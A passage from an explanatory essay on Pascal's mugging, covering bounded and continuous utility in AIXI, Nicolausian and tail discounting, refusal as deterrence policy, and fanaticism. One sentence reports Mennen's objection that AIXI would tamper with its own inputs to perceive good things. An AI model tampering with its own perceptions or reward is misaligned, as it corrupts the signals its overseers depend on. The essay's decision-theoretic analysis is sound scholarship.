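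Beckstead and Thomas also argue against every form of timidity. Their argument starts with a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change makes the rescue save 10,000, except that it fails one time in a hundred and then saves only 999. That seems clearly better. The next change makes it save 100,000, or 998 if it fails, and so on. After a thousand such improvements, the rescue saves 10^1,003 lives with a probability of 0.099 and otherwise none. Someone who is timid about saving lives may have to say that this is no better than the original chance of saving 1,000.

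An agent needs an upper limit on value to resist a mugger who promises happy life, but Yudkowsky's mugger threatens harm, so the agent needs a lower limit too. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit harder to believe, because further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad. An agent with a lower limit would barely mind another atrocity if it thought the world's value was already close to that limit.

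AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, predicts with a version of the Solomonoff prior and tries to maximize its reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions. They require this function to be continuous, which also bounds it, although that is not their aim. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of any history fixes its utility as closely as one likes. Without it, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Utility never exceeds 1 here, so a bound on utility does not by itself guarantee a best policy.

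Continuity also implies an upper bound on utility, at least for the finite sets of actions and perceptions that Wyeth and Hutter assume. Suppose there were no such bound. Since there are finitely many possible first steps, at least one must begin histories of arbitrarily high utility. The same is true of some second step after it, and so on. Together, these steps form an infinite history, and however long a beginning of it we take, other histories with the same beginning have arbitrarily high utility. This contradicts continuity, which requires histories that share a long enough beginning with this one to have utilities close to its own. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth calls the paper an early conference version without complete proofs, but this result needs only the definition of continuity.

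Such an agent could resist Bostrom's mugger, because perceptions far enough in the future can hardly affect its utility. A quadrillion happy days are worth little more to it than the first stretch of them. Bostrom's Pascal had rejected this kind of discounting. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that AIXI can pursue only what it perceives and would tamper with its own inputs to perceive good things. A utility function over histories lets the agent want things other than reward, but gives it no reason to care about the unseen victims of Yudkowsky's mugger.

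### Probabilities too small to count

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero in a 1714 letter. According to Beckstead and Thomas, the philosopher Bradley Monton, who recently defended the idea, named it Nicolausian discounting after Bernoulli. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* presents discounting as a protection against Pascal's mugging.

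The rule has a clear advantage over a penalty on beliefs because the agent can keep assigning the mugger's story a probability of 10^−146 without acting on it. If the sky tears open and the probability rises above the threshold, the agent starts to weigh the story in its decisions.

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes ignoring a probability if you would expect fewer than one success over all the deals of that kind in your lifetime. The rule is based on the usual justification for maximising expected value, that results average out over many tries. Suppose somebody offers to create 10^100 happy lives, and you think the chance they will is 10^−21. Even if you accepted one such offer every second for sixty years, about 1.9 billion in all, the chance that none would succeed would be 0.999999999998, so the results would almost certainly not average out.

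As the post concedes, a threshold of one expected success is too high, because most people never have a serious car crash and would have no reason to wear a seat belt. Readers found more problems:

- If an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases, you may ignore each risk separately, but the chance of getting at least one of the diseases is about 63%.
- If a disaster happens once every 79.99 years, you should devote your life to preventing it, but if it happens once every 80.01 years, you should ignore it.
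- A swindler can pay 10,000 people a dollar each to enter a lottery in which one of them, chosen at random, has to pay him $20,000 instead.

One reader defended the rule by comparing policies. Always guarding against small risks such as car crashes will probably leave you better off over a lifetime, while always paying muggers will almost certainly just lose you money. On this view, the right threshold is the one that gives you the best median outcome, the result that half of all possible lifetimes would exceed.

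But the post raises the question of whether the calculation should cover one person's lifetime or that of the whole species. The answer matters because a rule that looks sensible for one person can be disastrous when everyone follows it. If each of the eight billion people alive today ignored a separate one-in-a-billion chance of causing humanity's extinction, the expected number of such catastrophes would be eight.

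A lower threshold avoids some of these cases. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against risks of one in a million, which suggests that the threshold should be lower than that. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, an online post from October 2025, says that people have debated how to respond to the mugging far more than where a principled threshold would lie. A threshold far below one in a million could still exclude the mugger's 10^−146, but it might not exclude the 10^−15 of Balfour's stranger.

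Even with an agreed threshold, what the rule ignores depends on how one describes the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas consider a one in two chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. An agent that treats each way as a separate outcome ignores all of them, so it does not care whether it gets the ten years.

Beckstead and Thomas repair this with tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best and, at each end, ignores a share of the probability up to a small fixed threshold, except to break ties. The agent's ranking of gambles no longer depends on how finely it divides the outcomes. Oddly, though, creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, the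 agent will still give up any sure prize for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one.

The tie-breaking rule also makes some of the strange hypotheses matter again. A tail discounter refuses the mugger because losing five dollars is an ordinary loss, which is enough to settle the choice. But if two shops are equally good in every ordinary respect, it has to choose between them by their remote effects on human extinction. This is harmless when either shop will do, but an agent with the Solomonoff prior and unbounded utilities may be unable to break the tie, because its expected-utility sums diverge when they include extreme outcomes.

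### Refusing as a policy

Paying one mugger is likely to attract others, who would have no reason to try if the agent were known never to pay. An agent might therefore decide in advance never to pay. It would have to refuse even when paying looked better at the time, since a policy it dropped under pressure would deter nobody.

Saving the money that further muggers would take cannot justify such a policy. An agent with a million dollars can lose no more than that, which is worth a fifth of a life at five million dollars a life. At odds of 10^−146 and N = 10^150, a single refusal loses ten thousand lives in expectation. To be justified, the policy must therefore save lives, which it can do only if a readiness to pay attracts genuine threats as well as false ones.

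Let s₁ be the probability that a being with the power will seriously threaten an agent that is ready to pay, and s₀ the probability that it will seriously threaten an agent that never pays. Even an agent that is ready to pay cannot always prevent the killing, because it may have run out of money or the being may break its word. Let f be the share of cases in which this happens. The expected deaths are then

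- N × s₀ under a policy of refusing, and
- N × f × s₁ under a policy of paying.

Refusing is better if s₀ is smaller than f × s₁. If payment fails one time in a hundred, then for refusing to be better, powerful beings must be at least a hundred times less likely to threaten a refuser than someone who pays. This may be true of beings who want the money, but it is not true of those who make threats for fun or dislike people who refuse. As with the reversed threat, the choice depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities, multiplied by N.

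Deterrence also doesn't apply when there is no threat. Bostrom's mugger promises a reward, and an agent that refuses all such promises merely loses the reward if one is genuine. There is also nobody to deter in the choice between the two shops.

### Accepting the conclusion

The remaining option is to accept that a small enough chance of a large enough gain is worth any sure sacrifice. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended this view in 2022 and called it fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas say is nearly the same as what they call recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas find the view implausible, but they admit that our intuitions about it may be unreliable because people cannot really imagine payoffs of this size. Anyone who heard such an offer in real life would also suspect a trick or a hallucination, and that suspicion is difficult to set aside even in a thought experiment that rules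 out both.

Recklessness has problems that do not depend on such intuitions. In the eighteenth-century St Petersburg gamble, you have a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although you are certain to win only a finite amount. The gamble is therefore better than every one of its possible results. If you had two independent tickets, then whatever you won with the first, you would exchange your winnings for the second before its draw, even though the tickets were equally good to begin with.

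Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar gamble exists for every reckless agent, even one that does not calculate expected utility. For any prize x₀, a reckless agent prefers a 1/2 chance of some prize x₁ to x₀ for certain, a 1/4 chance of some prize x₂ to x₁ for certain, and so on. To this agent, a gamble that offers each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is again better than any of its possible results.

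A reckless agent also becomes obsessed with infinite rewards. For any sure finite prize, it prefers a tiny chance of some larger finite prize, and the same chance of an infinite prize is at least as good as that. It therefore prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good. This leads back to Pascal's wager, which the muggings were supposed to avoid by using finite numbers. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our distant descendants, almost certain that infinite value is impossible, choosing between building a utopia and searching for a way to create infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue until they were completely certain it was hopeless.

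People who reject recklessness may still have to act on it. Suppose that you are almost sure that value has a limit, but give some credence to a theory on which it has none, and that you handle this doubt by maximising expected utility as well. Under a few further assumptions, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that your own utility function is a weighted sum of the utility functions of the theories you take seriously:

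u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + ... + αₙuₙ

Because all the weights are positive, the sum is unbounded if any one of the functions is, however small that function's weight. A bound on utility therefore protects the agent only if the agent is certain of it, and a bell curve for the value of actions or a law about petty threats has the same weakness. Beckstead and Thomas note that an agent could avoid this by following the theory it considers most likely, which means giving up expected utility for questions about value.

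The argument for paying the mugger five dollars compares only a few hypotheses about one man. When a Solomonoff reasoner with unbounded utilities includes all the other hypotheses, neither paying nor refusing has a defined expected utility, so maximizing expected utility no longer recommends either option.
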